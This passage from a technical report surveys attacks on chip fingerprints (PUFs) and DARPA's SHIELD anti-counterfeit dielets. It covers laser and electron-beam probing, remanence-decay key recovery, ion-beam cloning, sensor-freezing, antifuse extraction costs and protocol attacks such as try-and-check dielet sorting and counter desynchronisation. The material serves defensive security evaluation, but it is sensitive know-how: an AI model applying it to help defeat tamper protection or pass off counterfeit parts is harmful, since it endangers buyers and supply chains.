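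However, the chip has to correct all errors before hashing, and Becker warns that the public helper data can reveal which responses are unreliable. This information is enough for the attack on unreliable responses, and Strieder and colleagues' attacks, described in the previous section, also start from helper data. Error correction and hashing also take up space on the chip. A chip with room for both usually has room for encryption, and can then use a weak PUF, which gives an attacker no responses to learn from.

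### A checklist for claims of resistance

A buyer or reviewer can put the following questions to anyone who says that software cannot predict a strong PUF.

- How many pairs did the test use, and how many could a real attacker collect? Even the slow tag reader described above would gather about 500 million response bits in a day.
- How many pairs does it take to break smaller versions of the design? Karimian recommends reporting this number instead of accuracy alone, and its growth with size gives a better idea of the safety margin than one failed attack.
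- Did the testers know the circuit and write a formula for it? They should assume that an attacker will reverse-engineer the design, as Becker did from the tag's test program.
- Did they ask the same challenges repeatedly and use the unstable answers?
- Did the same models, trained in the same way, break a plain arbiter PUF?
- Did the best model beat a program that always gives the more common answer?
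- How often does the chip repeat its own responses over the full range of temperature and voltage? A model that comes close to this figure can pass as the chip.
- Could someone simply record every response?
- Does the verifier hold a model of each part that a thief could copy?
- Have outsiders with real chips or published data tried to break the design, and for how long?

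## Testing whether the fingerprint can be read out or copied

An attacker who can open a chip or control its power supply may read the secret inside it, build other electronics that answer in its place, or physically alter a second chip until it gives the same response. Such an attacker doesn't have to learn the chip's behaviour from recorded responses. How the verifier checks the chip determines which of these attacks is needed.

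| Check | What an attacker needs to pass it |
|---|---|
| Key or certificate, over a network | The secret key, which any computer can use |
| Response table, over a network | The responses, or the internal delays from which to calculate them |
| Either of these at a connector | Other electronics that fit the connector and give the right answers |
| Raw start-up values, which the buyer reads with its own program from a chip of the right model | A second chip with physical alterations |
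| Any of these plus a photograph of the package | The same as above, in a package whose surface matches the record |

Most products use their SRAM PUF to derive a key, so an attacker who has read that key can answer authentication challenges from a laptop, without a physical clone. The attacker needs a clone only if the buyer reads the memory cells directly.

A clone only has to reproduce the original's responses to pass authentication, because the verifier measures nothing else. Rührmair, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels for Physical Unclonable Functions*, call this a functional clone and distinguish it from a perfect clone, which is an exact copy. They consider perfect clones infeasible because no factory can rebuild a complex object atom by atom.

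### Reading SRAM with a laser

A chip's transistors lie beneath several layers of metal wiring, which block the view from the front. Silicon lets near-infrared light through, so laboratories usually look for faults from the back of the chip, using instruments that attackers can also use.

Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013), in *Invasive PUF Analysis*, scanned a laser across the backs of two ordinary microcontrollers whose SRAM served as a PUF. The laser warms one spot of silicon at a time, which creates a tiny voltage there. The effect of this voltage on the chip's supply current depends on which transistors are switched on, so a map of the current reveals the stored bits. One scan recovered about 500 bytes from a chip made in a roughly 600 nm process, and another about 900 bytes from a 300 nm chip. The method requires the chip to be powered, with its clock stopped, and to draw a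 low, constant current.

A later review by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, shows a similar image of a 180 nm microcontroller. The cells were too small to see individually, but the pattern revealed the full response. The review also reports that an attacker can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM fingerprint. This contradicts the hope expressed by Herder and colleagues that cutting into a chip would disturb the secret. The transistors that determine the start-up values occupy a thin layer at the front, and makers choose SRAM because those values hardly react to outside influences. Helfmeier and colleagues describe tamper evidence in PUFs as "generally assumed and seldom verified".

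### Reading SRAM through its fading contents

*On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*, by Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann, describes an attack that doesn't require opening the chip. The attack targets devices that use the same SRAM first as a PUF and then as ordinary memory. These devices overwrite the PUF response with a known pattern, usually all zeros or all ones.

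When the power goes off, this pattern fades one cell at a time. On the two 65 nm test chips the team measured, it disappeared in about 2 milliseconds at room temperature. If the power returns sooner, some cells still hold the known value while the others have gone back to their start-up values, and the device derives its key from the mixture.

Suppose the known pattern is 1111 and the secret response is 0110. After a short interruption, the memory might hold 1110. An attacker who sees how the device answers with this pattern can try changing each of the four bits of 1111 in turn until the answer matches. After a longer interruption, the memory holds 0110, which differs from 1110 by one bit, so the attacker can find it the same way. The attacker can therefore recover a long response through many small searches instead of one impossibly large search.

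In practice several cells change at once, which makes each search bigger. For an authentication scheme with a 128-bit key, Oren and colleagues estimated that the searches would take about two months on one processor. They used a pulse generator and other common laboratory instruments. They measured the fading on real chips but did not run the search to the end.

The attack becomes much harder as the response gets longer. Without shortcuts, a 216-bit response could take up to 2^64 trials, or roughly 270 years on the same processor. Key generators often use thousands of cells, but this does not necessarily protect them, because error correction combines many cells into each bit of the key and the attacker has to search only the combined bits.

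A designer can stop the attack by reserving some memory for the PUF alone, or by making the device wait until all old data has faded. Both remedies burden a very cheap tag, which may have little memory and no clock. Overwriting the response with random bits should also help, because the attacker would no longer know the starting pattern.

### Altering a second chip to match

The best-known copying experiment is by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013), in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*. They used a focused ion beam, which can cut away tiny amounts of material, to alter the SRAM of a second chip from the back. Their pictures show cells in which they trimmed or disconnected single transistors. By weakening one side of a cell, they could choose its value at power-up. The altered chip gave the same response as the original, and its memory still worked normally. To their knowledge,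 it was the first physical clone of any PUF.

This was a proof of concept on a small memory, and copying a commercial part would take many more cuts. However, two chips of the same design already agree in about half of their cells, and the more errors a verifier tolerates to allow for noise, the fewer of the remaining cells a cloner has to alter. If a verifier accepts 64 wrong bits out of 256, a cloner starts with about 128 wrong bits and has to change only half of those. The key generator that Schrijen and van der Leest designed has 8,415 cells and corrects errors in about 21% of them. A cloner would have to reduce the difference from 50% to 21% by altering about 2,400 cells, and would also have to copy the helper data.

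A verifier could look for such a clone by measuring how quickly each cell's contents fade. Oren and colleagues found almost no correlation between the fading times of corresponding cells on their two chips. An altered chip would have the right start-up values but probably the wrong fading times. Electronics that imitate the chip would need an accurate timer to reproduce the fading times.

The team estimates that the order in which n cells fade contains about n log n bits of information. The usable amount is smaller, because each cell wavered between its two values for a median of 56 microseconds. Only about 30 such intervals fit into the period in which the cells faded, so each cell contributes less than five bits. The team had not yet tested how temperature and ageing affect the fading times, which a verifier would have to know before rejecting parts.

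### Measuring delays from outside the circuit

Transistors give off faint infrared light when they switch. In *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs* (2014), Tajik, Dietz and colleagues used this light to time the signals in an arbiter circuit. They tested an eight-stage design on a 180 nm programmable chip, which they opened and polished from the back. The measuring equipment cost about €30,000. By repeating each challenge 50 million times, which took 12.5 seconds, they measured delays to within about 6 picoseconds.

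Researchers first measured how changing each challenge bit separately affected the time gap between the two signals, then added these effects to predict the gap for other challenges. For one challenge, they predicted a gap of 195 picoseconds and measured 199.

Since the attacker never needs the responses, hiding them behind an XOR or a hash function gives no protection. Tajik and colleagues calculate that attacking nine 64-stage arbiters would take 585 challenges, compared with the 350 million challenge-response pairs that Becker lists for regression. At 12.5 seconds per challenge, recording would take about two hours, or four if each track has to be recorded separately.

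Their test circuit was simpler than a real arbiter PUF because its two tracks never crossed. They calculate that fully describing an ordinary 64-stage arbiter would take 256 measurements, some of them partway along the tracks. The delay differences were also large, averaging 65 picoseconds per changed bit in the example above. If the differences in a compact custom circuit are only a few picoseconds, this equipment might not resolve them.

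Power consumption can also reveal information about the races. Rührmair and colleagues estimated how many arbiters in an XOR design output a 1, though not which ones, and gave this number to a learning program. They modelled FPGA designs with up to 16 arbiters and 512 stages. The power traces looked almost identical until the team processed them statistically. A second version of the attack measured timing with an extra circuit on the FPGA. An attacker with a finished chip would have to use the chip's built-in test circuits for this measurement.

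Ring oscillators can be attacked in a similar way, because each ring produces an electromagnetic signal at its own frequency. An attacker who can measure the frequencies and tell which ring produces which signal knows the outcome of every comparison. Rührmair and colleagues mention two studies, from 2011 and 2013, in which Merli and colleagues used electromagnetic analysis on ring-oscillator PUFs. Tajik and colleagues describe the first as semi-invasive, meaning that the attacker opens the package but leaves the circuit intact.

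### Newer chips and sharper instruments

Smaller transistors made the optical attacks harder. Optical methods can distinguish details of about 1,000 nm, or 200 nm with a special lens, according to *Comparative Study of E-beam and Optical Probing Approaches in Attacking the ICs* (Amini, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2024). *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020), which is about extracting a different kind of secret key, argues that when transistors are small, one optical spot covers many gates and is very hard or impossible to interpret.

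Electron beams have a resolution of about 1 nm, which largely removes this limit. They are also suited to reading a PUF's start-up values, which stay constant once the chip has power. In experiments by Amini and colleagues, the electron beam showed constant signals clearly, while the optical methods worked poorly on signals that switched fewer than 100,000 times a second. However, the attacker must first remove almost all the silicon behind the transistors. Silicon carries away heat, so a thinned chip can overheat while running. One of the team's chips cracked and failed after they thinned it to 0.025 mm, which is still too thick for the electron beam.

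Their experiments used a 180 nm chip, so they do not show how well an attack would work on a current processor. Asadizanjani (2024), in *Electron Beam Probing (EBP)*, states that researchers have read active transistors on advanced processes, and that an adversary could extract data from chips below 7 nm within days. The article describes general capabilities and gives no success rate for any product. *E-beam Probing for Hardware Security Assessment of Data Leakage in Microcontrollers* (2026) reports using an electron beam to extract data from a running microcontroller's flash memory. The beam could capture a signal that occurred only once.

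The back of the chip has also become easier to reach, because the die in a flip-chip package lies face down with its back on top. Nagata and Miki (2024), in *Si Substrate Backside*, call this surface an emerging target for physical attacks. An attacker must also find the right registers among millions of others. *Through the Looking-Glass* reports locating registers through a chip's own test circuits and then reading them optically, even after the chip had restricted its test mode.

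None of these works reports reading an SRAM PUF on a current processor. But the limits of optical microscopes are a poor reason to consider such a PUF safe, because attackers can switch to electron beams.

### Sensors, masking and short exposure

Many secure chips have sensors that erase the key if the clock stops or the supply voltage changes. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around them that worked on two models of 28 nm FPGA. If the voltage drops quickly to a certain range, the chip's logic stops switching but its memory cells keep their contents. The sensors' alarm circuits are also logic, so they freeze before they can erase anything.

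The team then read secret bits from the frozen registers in two ways. They scanned a laser across the back of the chip, and they sent high-frequency signals through the chip's power connections and measured how the stored bits changed the signals. The second method does not require opening the package. Each method worked with a single recording.

A single recording also defeats masking, a defence that splits each secret bit into random parts. For example, a chip can store a secret 1 as either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, choosing at random each time. Averaging many recordings of one part reveals nothing about the secret, but someone who captures both parts at the same moment can combine them to recover the bit.

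Mitard and colleagues chose boards with direct access to the chip's core power supply. They also assume that the attacker can practise on an identical device and roughly knows the clock speed. An attacker who owns the machine may be able to meet these conditions by modifying its circuit board. The targets were ordinary registers on FPGAs, so a chip with different sensors might react in time. The researchers discuss countermeasures but warn that many require changes outside the chip or do not suit existing hardware.

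A designer can also give an attacker less time to capture the PUF response by reading it only briefly and erasing it immediately afterwards, but the attacker can restart the device and try again. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that whenever a chip reads its PUF, the secret travels along wires and into registers, where an attacker may be able to probe it. A strong PUF could supply a new key each time, but a device needs the same key again to decrypt its stored data.

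### Fingerprints that opening the device destroys

Because ordinary SRAM barely reacts to tampering, Helfmeier and colleagues recommend tying the response to the condition of the whole device. They cite a protective coating from 2006 that is itself the PUF. Removing or damaging the coating to reach the circuit changes the response, so the key is lost.

Other designs wrap an entire circuit board. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a foil with two layers of crossing electrodes. A circuit inside measures the capacitance between them and derives a key that protects the device's other keys. Drilling a hole 0.3 mm wide destroys two electrodes, removes 80 bits of entropy from the response and changes the key. An attacker who knew everything else about the response would still face about 10^24 possibilities for the missing 80 bits, though the helper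 data might reduce that number.

Damage is difficult to tell from noise because the foil's electrical properties can vary with temperature and age. Error correction has to remove those changes without also correcting the effect of a small hole. A maker therefore has to test the finished key generator with the smallest hole an attacker could use, at the temperatures where the foil is noisiest. The result for a 0.3 mm drill does not show what a much finer tool would do.

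Older enclosures rely on sensors that need continuous power, usually from a battery, to detect a break-in and erase the secrets. According to *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025), a PUF enclosure can be switched off, because a damaged foil will produce the wrong key at the next start. But while the device is running, the key is already in memory. Petrie and Aarne note that measuring the PUF again could take seconds, whereas an active sensor can respond within milliseconds, so a device needs both a PUF and an active sensor.

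*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests exploring such enclosures for AI hardware because they would not need a battery. Cooling is an obstacle, since Petrie and Aarne estimate that an enclosure must dissipate up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Repairs would also be awkward because opening the enclosure destroys the key, so the maker must then re-enrol the device.

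Protection can also be built into the chip. Amini and colleagues list shields and coatings for the back of the chip, and sensors that detect when somebody polishes it. But Gao, Wang and colleagues argue in *iPROBE V2* that existing shields offer only limited resistance to an attacker with a focused ion beam. According to a 2019 article from ASM International, a society for materials engineers, attackers can obtain newer instruments more easily than designers can keep an existing chip generation's protection up to date.

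### Compared with a key in fuses

Many chips store their keys in antifuses, memory cells that the maker programs by permanently puncturing a thin insulating layer. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, 2025) extracted antifuse data from a 40 nm Raspberry Pi microcontroller, although the chip industry widely regards antifuses as very hard to read. They removed the layers above the memory and scanned it with a low-power ion beam, which made programmed and unprogrammed cells look different. The basic method reads cells in pairs and shows only whether at least one of them holds a 1. This is enough to recover a key if the neighbouring cells are empty.

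| | Key in antifuses | Key from an SRAM PUF |
|---|---|---|
| With the power off | The cells still hold the key | Only slight differences between transistors remain |
| Condition of the chip during the attack | May be dead, as long as the fuse cells survive | The memory must still power up |
| Chances to read it | Until the attacker damages the cells | At every restart |
| While the chip uses the key | In wires and registers | In wires and registers, with the raw response also exposed during key derivation |
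| Other routes to the secret | Flaws in the software that handles the key | The same flaws, plus attacks on the helper data |
| After a successful attack | The chip is destroyed | The chip may still work, so its owner may not notice |

A PUF therefore makes it harder to extract a key from a chip that is switched off. The attacker has to thin or probe the chip without breaking it and then take the reading at the right moment. This advantage disappears once the chip is running, because its encryption circuit needs the key as ordinary bits, whether or not they came from a PUF. Helfmeier and colleagues add that an attacker may not need the key. A processor has to decrypt data before working on it, so an attacker who can probe the processor can read the decrypted data directly.

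Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers not to store long-lived secrets unencrypted in fuses. A chip that has both fuses and a PUF could encrypt the data in its fuses with a key from the PUF. An attacker who reads the fuses of a dead chip would then obtain only encrypted data.

### What a copy costs

Zonenberg and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the cost of the antifuse attack. A focused ion beam costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, but they found that a university laboratory rents one out for about $200 an hour, or two to three times as much with an operator. They estimate that a new chip model takes one to two weeks of preparation, after which each chip takes one to two days. If the instrument runs for eight hours on each of those days, the rental is between $1,600 and $9,600 per chip. The actual cost may be lower, since part of the work is done away from the instrument.

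The cost per copy depends mainly on how many copies can share one stolen key. The table uses illustrative costs of $20,000 for preparation and $5,000 for each extraction.

| Plan | Cost per copy |
|---|---|
| One key in one copy | $25,000 |
| One key in 100 copies | $250 |
| A different key in each of 100 copies | $5,200, plus 100 genuine chips |

If buyers check certificates offline, a counterfeiter can use one key in all 100 copies. If the maker logs every check and revokes duplicated identities, the counterfeiter has to extract a new key for each copy. That wouldn't be worthwhile for a one-dollar microcontroller, but it could be profitable for a $30,000 processor, especially if the keys come from scrapped chips that cost almost nothing. The counterfeiter also needs hardware that performs well enough to satisfy the buyer, so the most likely copies are lower-grade or altered chips with the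 identity of a better chip.

Physical clones don't get cheaper in the same way, because the cloner has to alter each one individually. If each of the 2,400 cells in the earlier example took one minute, a single clone would need 40 hours of machine time, or $8,000 at the university's rate. The cloner would also have to pay for reading the original.

These figures come from a 40 nm microcontroller and an invented editing speed, so a maker of advanced processors can't apply them directly to its own chips. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. A maker could get a better estimate by giving an independent laboratory several finished parts and a fixed budget, then recording how long the first extraction took and how much each further one cost.

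## DARPA's SHIELD authentication dielets

A maker that doesn't want to build a fingerprint into a chip can instead put a second, much smaller chip, called a dielet, into the same package and authenticate that one. DARPA opened its dielet program, Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD), to proposals in February 2014. The host chip's design doesn't have to change. A buyer can check a part that is dead or unpowered, because the reader powers the dielet by radio. However, a successful check authenticates only the dielet, and the buyer has to infer that the right chip is next to it.

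### The call, the contracts and the schedule

DARPA asked for a dielet 100 micrometres (0.1 mm) on each side that would cost less than a cent. It had to contain a full encryption circuit and passive sensors that record signs of tampering, such as exposure to light, even without power. The dielet would have no electrical connection to its host. Manufacturers could insert it during packaging or attach it to finished parts they already trusted, including obsolete ones that can no longer be given an on-chip fingerprint. DARPA promised "100 percent assurance" against recycled parts, overproduction, test rejects, false markings, clones and covert repackaging.

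In January 2015 DARPA awarded $12.3 million to Northrop Grumman and $6.8 million to the research institute SRI International, according to Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program*. Earlier that month it awarded $4.1 million to Draper, an engineering laboratory in Massachusetts. Northrop and SRI each developed a complete system, while Draper worked on sensors and on ways to make a dielet break when someone removes it.

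RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) reports that Northrop's team planned to demonstrate the basic technology by July 2016, then finish a working dielet and deliver 1,000 of them by January 2018. In a trial ending in January 2019, the team would mix counterfeits with genuine parts to see whether the system caught them. Northrop hoped production could start later in 2019.

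### One check, step by step

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *DTR-SHIELD*, describe the example protocol that DARPA published with its call:

1. An operator holds the reader close to the dielet, and the reader's radio field powers it.
2. The dielet transmits its serial number, and a phone connected to the reader passes the number to a server.
3. The server looks up the dielet's key and sends back a random challenge.
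4. The dielet encrypts the challenge and the state of its sensors with its own key.
5. The server decrypts the answer. The dielet passes if the challenge comes back unchanged and the sensors show no tampering.
6. The phone displays the verdict.

The phone never learns the key, so it can't produce a valid answer itself. But a dishonest seller's phone can display any verdict, so the buyer needs to use its own equipment. The same is true when checking a part from photographs of its package.

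In SRI's system, an Android device controls the reader and connects to an Amazon cloud server that stores the keys. Bernstein and colleagues report that a check takes 1 to 2 seconds, including internet delays. At 1.5 seconds per chip, checking a reel of 3,000 would take about 75 minutes. Except for slow single-head models, the machines that place chips on boards handle several parts a second, so checking every chip during placement would slow them to a fraction of their normal speed. To avoid this, a factory would have to check the chips beforehand or check many at once.

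### SRI's design and Northrop's

*A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, by Kane, Braun and colleagues, describes SRI's dielet. It has two antennas on the chip itself, whereas an ordinary radio tag needs an external antenna. A 2016 talk by Ralston and Chorosinski, *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) using Small "Dielets"*, presents Northrop's plans. Kilopass (2017), Northrop's memory supplier, describes how the dielet stores its key.

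| | SRI | Northrop Grumman |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 28 nm | 14 nm |
| Thickness | 0.03 mm | 0.02 mm (planned) |
| Identity | 64-bit serial number and 256-bit key in permanent memory | Serial number and key in 320 bits of one-time-programmable memory |
| Sensor | None described | Detects the heat of soldering |
| Reported progress | Successful checks, and a dielet built into the package of a Xilinx FPGA | A dielet with working key storage |

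Northrop's 320 bits are exactly enough for a serial number and key of the same lengths as SRI's.

Neither design needs a PUF to answer a challenge. But Serge Leef, who took over SHIELD at DARPA in 2018, said that the manufacturer obtains each dielet's identity from a PUF. He said this in *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, an article from the US military electronics association AFCEA, and did not say which design it applied to. The manufacturer might use a PUF once to generate a random number and then store it, but every later check would depend on the stored copy.

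Protection against cloning therefore depends on how hard it is to read the memory, and Zonenberg and colleagues' antifuse attack shows that at least one kind of one-time-programmable memory can be read. Someone who extracted a dielet's key would not need to manufacture another chip 0.1 mm wide, because any radio chip containing the key would pass if it fit into the package and followed the protocol, at least until the server detected the duplicate serial number.

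### Cutting, loading and placing the dielets

According to RFID Journal, a 300 mm silicon wafer yields 3.5 million dielets. By area alone, the wafer would hold about 7 million, so the cutting lanes and unusable edge take up about half of it. At one cent each, the 3.5 million dielets would bring in $35,000, which would have to cover the cost of the silicon, testing, cutting, key loading and handling.

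People had little experience handling such small chips. DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015) shows dummy dielets that researchers made just to practise cutting, sorting, picking up and placing them. Georgia Tech's packaging centre developed a cutting and handling method for Northrop's team.

SRI loads the serial number and key at wafer probe, when the factory touches each chip with test needles before cutting the wafer. SRI also enters both values in the server's database. Loading a wafer of 3.5 million dielets one at a time, at one second each, would take 40 days, so the factory has to load many in parallel.

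*Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD* (Jin and van Dijk, 2019) proposes that each dielet generate its own key and serial number with a built-in random number generator. Lee and colleagues explain that a strong radio antenna could power the whole wafer, so all the dielets could do this at once, within microseconds. But the factory would still have to read the values from each dielet and send them to the server, so the method removes only part of the delay.

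For its demonstration, SRI used a package from the ceramics company Kyocera with a small well for the dielet. Under SRI's business plan, chip makers would instead send finished parts to a SHIELD facility, which would add the dielets and return the parts or forward them to a distributor. Makers could then tag only parts that have passed their final test, but this would add another stop to a supply chain that already has too many. The facility could also tag a counterfeit that somebody slipped into the shipment, so the maker would need to check that the same parts came back.

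### Sensors for heat and X-rays

Northrop's dielet uses a thin film from Sandia Labs to record the heat that recyclers use to remove a chip from its board. The film's electrical resistance changes at soldering temperatures. The design target was to detect exposure to at least 220 °C, and RFID Journal reports that the film might also show how many such exposures had occurred.

Legitimate assembly also melts solder. A new part should show no soldering since it left the maker, while a part on a finished board may show one or two soldering cycles. A recycled part on the same board might show only one or two more, so the server needs a record of the part's history to interpret the reading. A careful recycler might also be able to stay below the sensor's threshold, since tin-lead solder melts at 183 °C.

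Draper's sensor holds electric charge on a conductor surrounded by insulation, as flash memory does. A trusted site charges and calibrates it, then permanently disables recharging. Heat or X-rays later drain some of the charge, and the remaining voltage indicates the amount of exposure. In *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*, Freifeld and Chaparala tested the sensor through up to five soldering cycles, each with about 90 seconds above 200 °C.

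Freifeld and Chaparala also exposed the sensor to X-rays and found that an absorbed dose of 700 rads lowered the voltage about as much as one soldering cycle. A detailed three-dimensional X-ray scan of a chip typically delivers around 20,000 rads, nearly 30 times as much. They conclude that the sensor would certainly detect such a scan.

However, the voltage alone doesn't show what caused the loss. A moderate X-ray dose during a factory's quality inspection could look like an extra soldering. The package also affects the result, since 0.25 mm of the metal alloy Kovar would block the test's X-rays completely. A maker would have to calibrate the sensor in the finished package and list the X-ray inspections that a part may legitimately undergo.

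### Making the dielet break

Draper also made dielets that break when someone tries to remove them. It thinned a wafer to 0.01 mm and etched a pattern 0.007 mm deep into the back, leaving 0.003 mm of silicon in places. Prying such a dielet out of its package should shatter it, or bend it enough to change how its circuits behave.

The dielet still has to survive being picked up, placed and sealed into the package. Freifeld and Chaparala made and tested many patterns to check their computer model, and found that some strengthened the silicon instead of weakening it. They don't report how many dielets broke when someone tried to remove them from a package or during normal assembly, and a buyer would need both rates.

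An attacker might also avoid touching the dielet by cutting out the block of package material around it and fitting that block into another package. This would put less stress on the dielet than prying it out and would not expose it to light. A realistic test of fragility should therefore include both methods.

### Sorting moved dielets in secret

Jin and van Dijk found a flaw in DARPA's example protocol that makes imperfect sensors much less useful. The dielet encrypts the challenge and its sensor state separately, and the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same input and key always give the same output. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

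1. Send a challenge to a genuine part and record the answer.
2. Move its dielet to a counterfeit chip.
3. Send the same challenge again and compare the answers.

If the answers are identical, the sensors did not register the move. If the answers differ, the attacker discards the dielet. The attacker doesn't need the key, and these readings never reach the server. Jin and van Dijk call this a *try-and-check* attack.

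If moving a dielet trips a sensor 90% of the time, an attacker who moves 1,000 dielets will have about 100 that still pass. An attacker who has the secret test can identify all of them and sell 100 counterfeits without raising an alarm. Without the test, the attacker would have to guess which parts would pass. The chance that ten of them would all pass is 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion, so the maker would almost certainly learn that somebody was moving dielets. DARPA's design relied on this risk of exposure to deter counterfeiters.

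Because the sensor state is encrypted separately, its encrypted form doesn't depend on the challenge, and an attacker could record it before moving the dielet. A small circuit in the counterfeit package could later forward each new challenge to the moved dielet and replace the sensor half of its answer with the old recording. Even a dielet whose sensor had tripped would then pass authentication, although fitting such a circuit between the reader and the dielet would be difficult.

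### A counter that changes every answer

Jin and van Dijk's remedy is a counter that increases with every check, so that the dielet never encrypts the same input twice. The dielet encrypts the challenge and the counter together, then XORs the start of the result with its sensor state, followed by zeros:

answer = Enc(challenge, counter) XOR (sensor state, 000…0)

The table shows a shortened, made-up example in which the first two bits of the second row are the sensor state and 01 means "intact".

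| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the encrypted block | 10110010 | 00101101 |
| Sensor state and zeros | 01000000 | 01000000 |
| Answer | 11110010 | 01101101 |

The server has the key and the counter, so it can calculate the encrypted block and XOR it with the answer. Both checks give 01000000. The six zeros show that the dielet has the right key, and the first two bits show that its sensors are intact. An attacker sees two answers that look unrelated and can't tell whether the sensor state has changed.

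In a version with 50-bit answers, the server accepts any of eight successive counter values, in case earlier answers got lost. A random guess would pass about once in 140 trillion attempts.

The new protocol also sends less data, which matters because the dielet runs on radio power. *RSA Background and Timing Attack* (Van Dijk, Haider and colleagues, 2017), a lecture that also covers SHIELD, puts the exchange between dielet and reader at 258 bits, down from 448.

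| | DARPA's example | With the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 64 bits | 128 bits |
| Part of the serial number sent back to the dielet | None | 30 bits |
| Challenge | 128 bits | 50 bits |
| Answer | 256 bits | 50 bits |
| Total | 448 bits | 258 bits |
| Encryptions by the dielet | 2 | 1 |
| Exchanges with the server | 2 | 1 |

The additional circuits for this protocol and for starting up new dielets take up 4% of the dielet's area in a 32 nm process. The encryption circuit takes up 55%.

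The counter does not stop an attacker from using the official server to test moved dielets. A counterfeiter could pose as a customer, submit 1,000 of them and sell the 100 that pass. But this would leave 900 failures on record, so the operator could block the account and every dielet submitted through it. The remedy works only if somebody watches for such patterns and acts on them.

The XOR also lets an attacker change the sensor bits in transit. If a tripped dielet's state is 10, a circuit between it and the reader can flip the first two bits of the answer, and the server will read 01, or "intact". The attacker doesn't need the key, because the flips leave the zeros unchanged. Encrypting the sensor state in the same block as the challenge and counter would prevent this, since changing any bit of the encrypted block would scramble everything in it. The dielet would then have to send all 128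 bits of the block instead of 50.

### Disabling a genuine dielet

A counter also limits how many times anyone can check a part. The proposed eight-bit counter allows about 250 checks. That is plenty for a component that changes hands 15 times, but daily checks would use it up within a year.

Attackers could use the counter to make genuine parts fail authentication. In Jin and van Dijk's protocol, a dielet transmits the first 30 bits of its serial number and answers any reader that sends them back. Each answer increases the dielet's counter but not the server's. After eight of these readings, the server's search no longer reaches the dielet's counter value, and the part fails every later check. At one reading a second, a person with a reader could disable 450 parts in an hour.

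Van Dijk and colleagues explain that DARPA accepted attacks on single dielets but wanted protection against those on whole batches. The 30 bits protect batches because a broadcast message would match only about one dielet in a billion. The counter can also reveal secret readings. If a dielet's counter is three ahead of the server's, either three responses were lost or somebody queried the dielet without the server.

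Lee and colleagues tried to prevent attacks on single dielets by making the server prove its identity first. The server encrypts a challenge of its own, and the dielet increases its counter only if the encrypted value is correct. The dielet must perform two or three encryptions instead of one and exchange another 100 bits with the reader. Lee and colleagues list the new total as 258 bits, but their formula gives 358. Their design also brings back the second exchange with the server.

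This stops someone who has only a reader, but not someone who can start genuine checks and block the dielet's answers. The server approves each check and the dielet increases its counter, but the answer never reaches the server. After eight blocked answers, the two counters are again too far apart. The server would still have a record of eight unfinished checks, which it could treat as a warning.

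### Transport before insertion

Dielets are most exposed to theft on the way from the factory that makes them to the plant that packages the host chips. At that stage they are genuine and have valid keys, but nobody has yet tied them to specific parts, so a thief could put them into counterfeits.

Jin and van Dijk propose activating each dielet in two stages. At the factory, the dielet generates its key and serial number and sets its counter to one, and the server stores an inactive record. After insertion at the packaging plant, the dielet completes one special check, which switches on its sensors, moves the counter to two, and activates the server's record.

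A stolen dielet fails ordinary checks because its record is still inactive. If a thief runs the special check in transit without access to the server, the counter moves to two, and the packaging plant can't activate that dielet. A fake dielet added to the box has no record.

Jin and van Dijk assume that the dielet factory and the packaging plant are both honest. A dishonest plant could activate a dielet in a part that failed its test or in a clone. Dielets do make overproduction harder, because a plant that receives 10,000 dielets can't authenticate 11,000 parts with them. The maker still has to account for every dielet the plant reports as broken.

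### What a pass implies about the host

The dielet isn't wired to the host, so it can't test what the host is or whether it works. The two are linked only by a record in the server's database that someone put this dielet into that part, and by the physical difficulty of separating them. The table shows what this means for the six threats DARPA listed.

| Threat | What exposes it | What this depends on |
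|---|---|---|
| Recycled parts | The heat sensor | Knowing how many solderings are normal |
| Overproduced parts | The lack of a valid dielet | Control over spare dielets |
| Test rejects | No dielet, or a cancelled serial number | Adding dielets after the final test, or a current record |
| False grade or date | The server's record | A buyer who compares it with the marking |
| Clones | The lack of a valid dielet | Nobody moving a genuine dielet or copying its key |
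| Covert repackaging | A broken dielet or a tripped sensor | Sensors that catch every way of opening the package |

In three of these cases, a missing dielet may be the only sign of trouble. A buyer can rely on that sign only if every genuine part of that type has a dielet, so a missing one is weak evidence during a changeover or for old stock.

A counterfeiter who moves a dielet to another chip needs a donor of the type being imitated, because the dielet's record identifies the part it came from. As with reused packages, a scrapped part is the cheapest donor, but its heat sensor has already recorded at least one soldering. A state that wants to place one altered chip in a particular weapon could afford a new donor. It could also leave the dielet in place and replace the host die, if it found a way to do this without tripping the sensors.

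Bernstein and colleagues suggest tying the dielet more closely to the host die by building its circuit into unused space there, for example on a spare connection pad. Nobody could then replace the host die and keep the identity, but the maker would have to change the host's design, which SHIELD was meant to avoid. Alternatively, the plant could read the host's SRAM fingerprint when it activates the dielet, and store the fingerprint and the dielet's identity in the same record. A buyer who later checks both has evidence that the enrolled die is still in the same package as the enrolled dielet.

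### Targets and results

| Property | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.1 mm square | SRI built dielets of this size |
| Cost | Less than one cent | Around one cent, by DARPA's account, without volume production |
| Power | Less than 50 microwatts | Northrop's key memory uses 10 microwatts; no total given |
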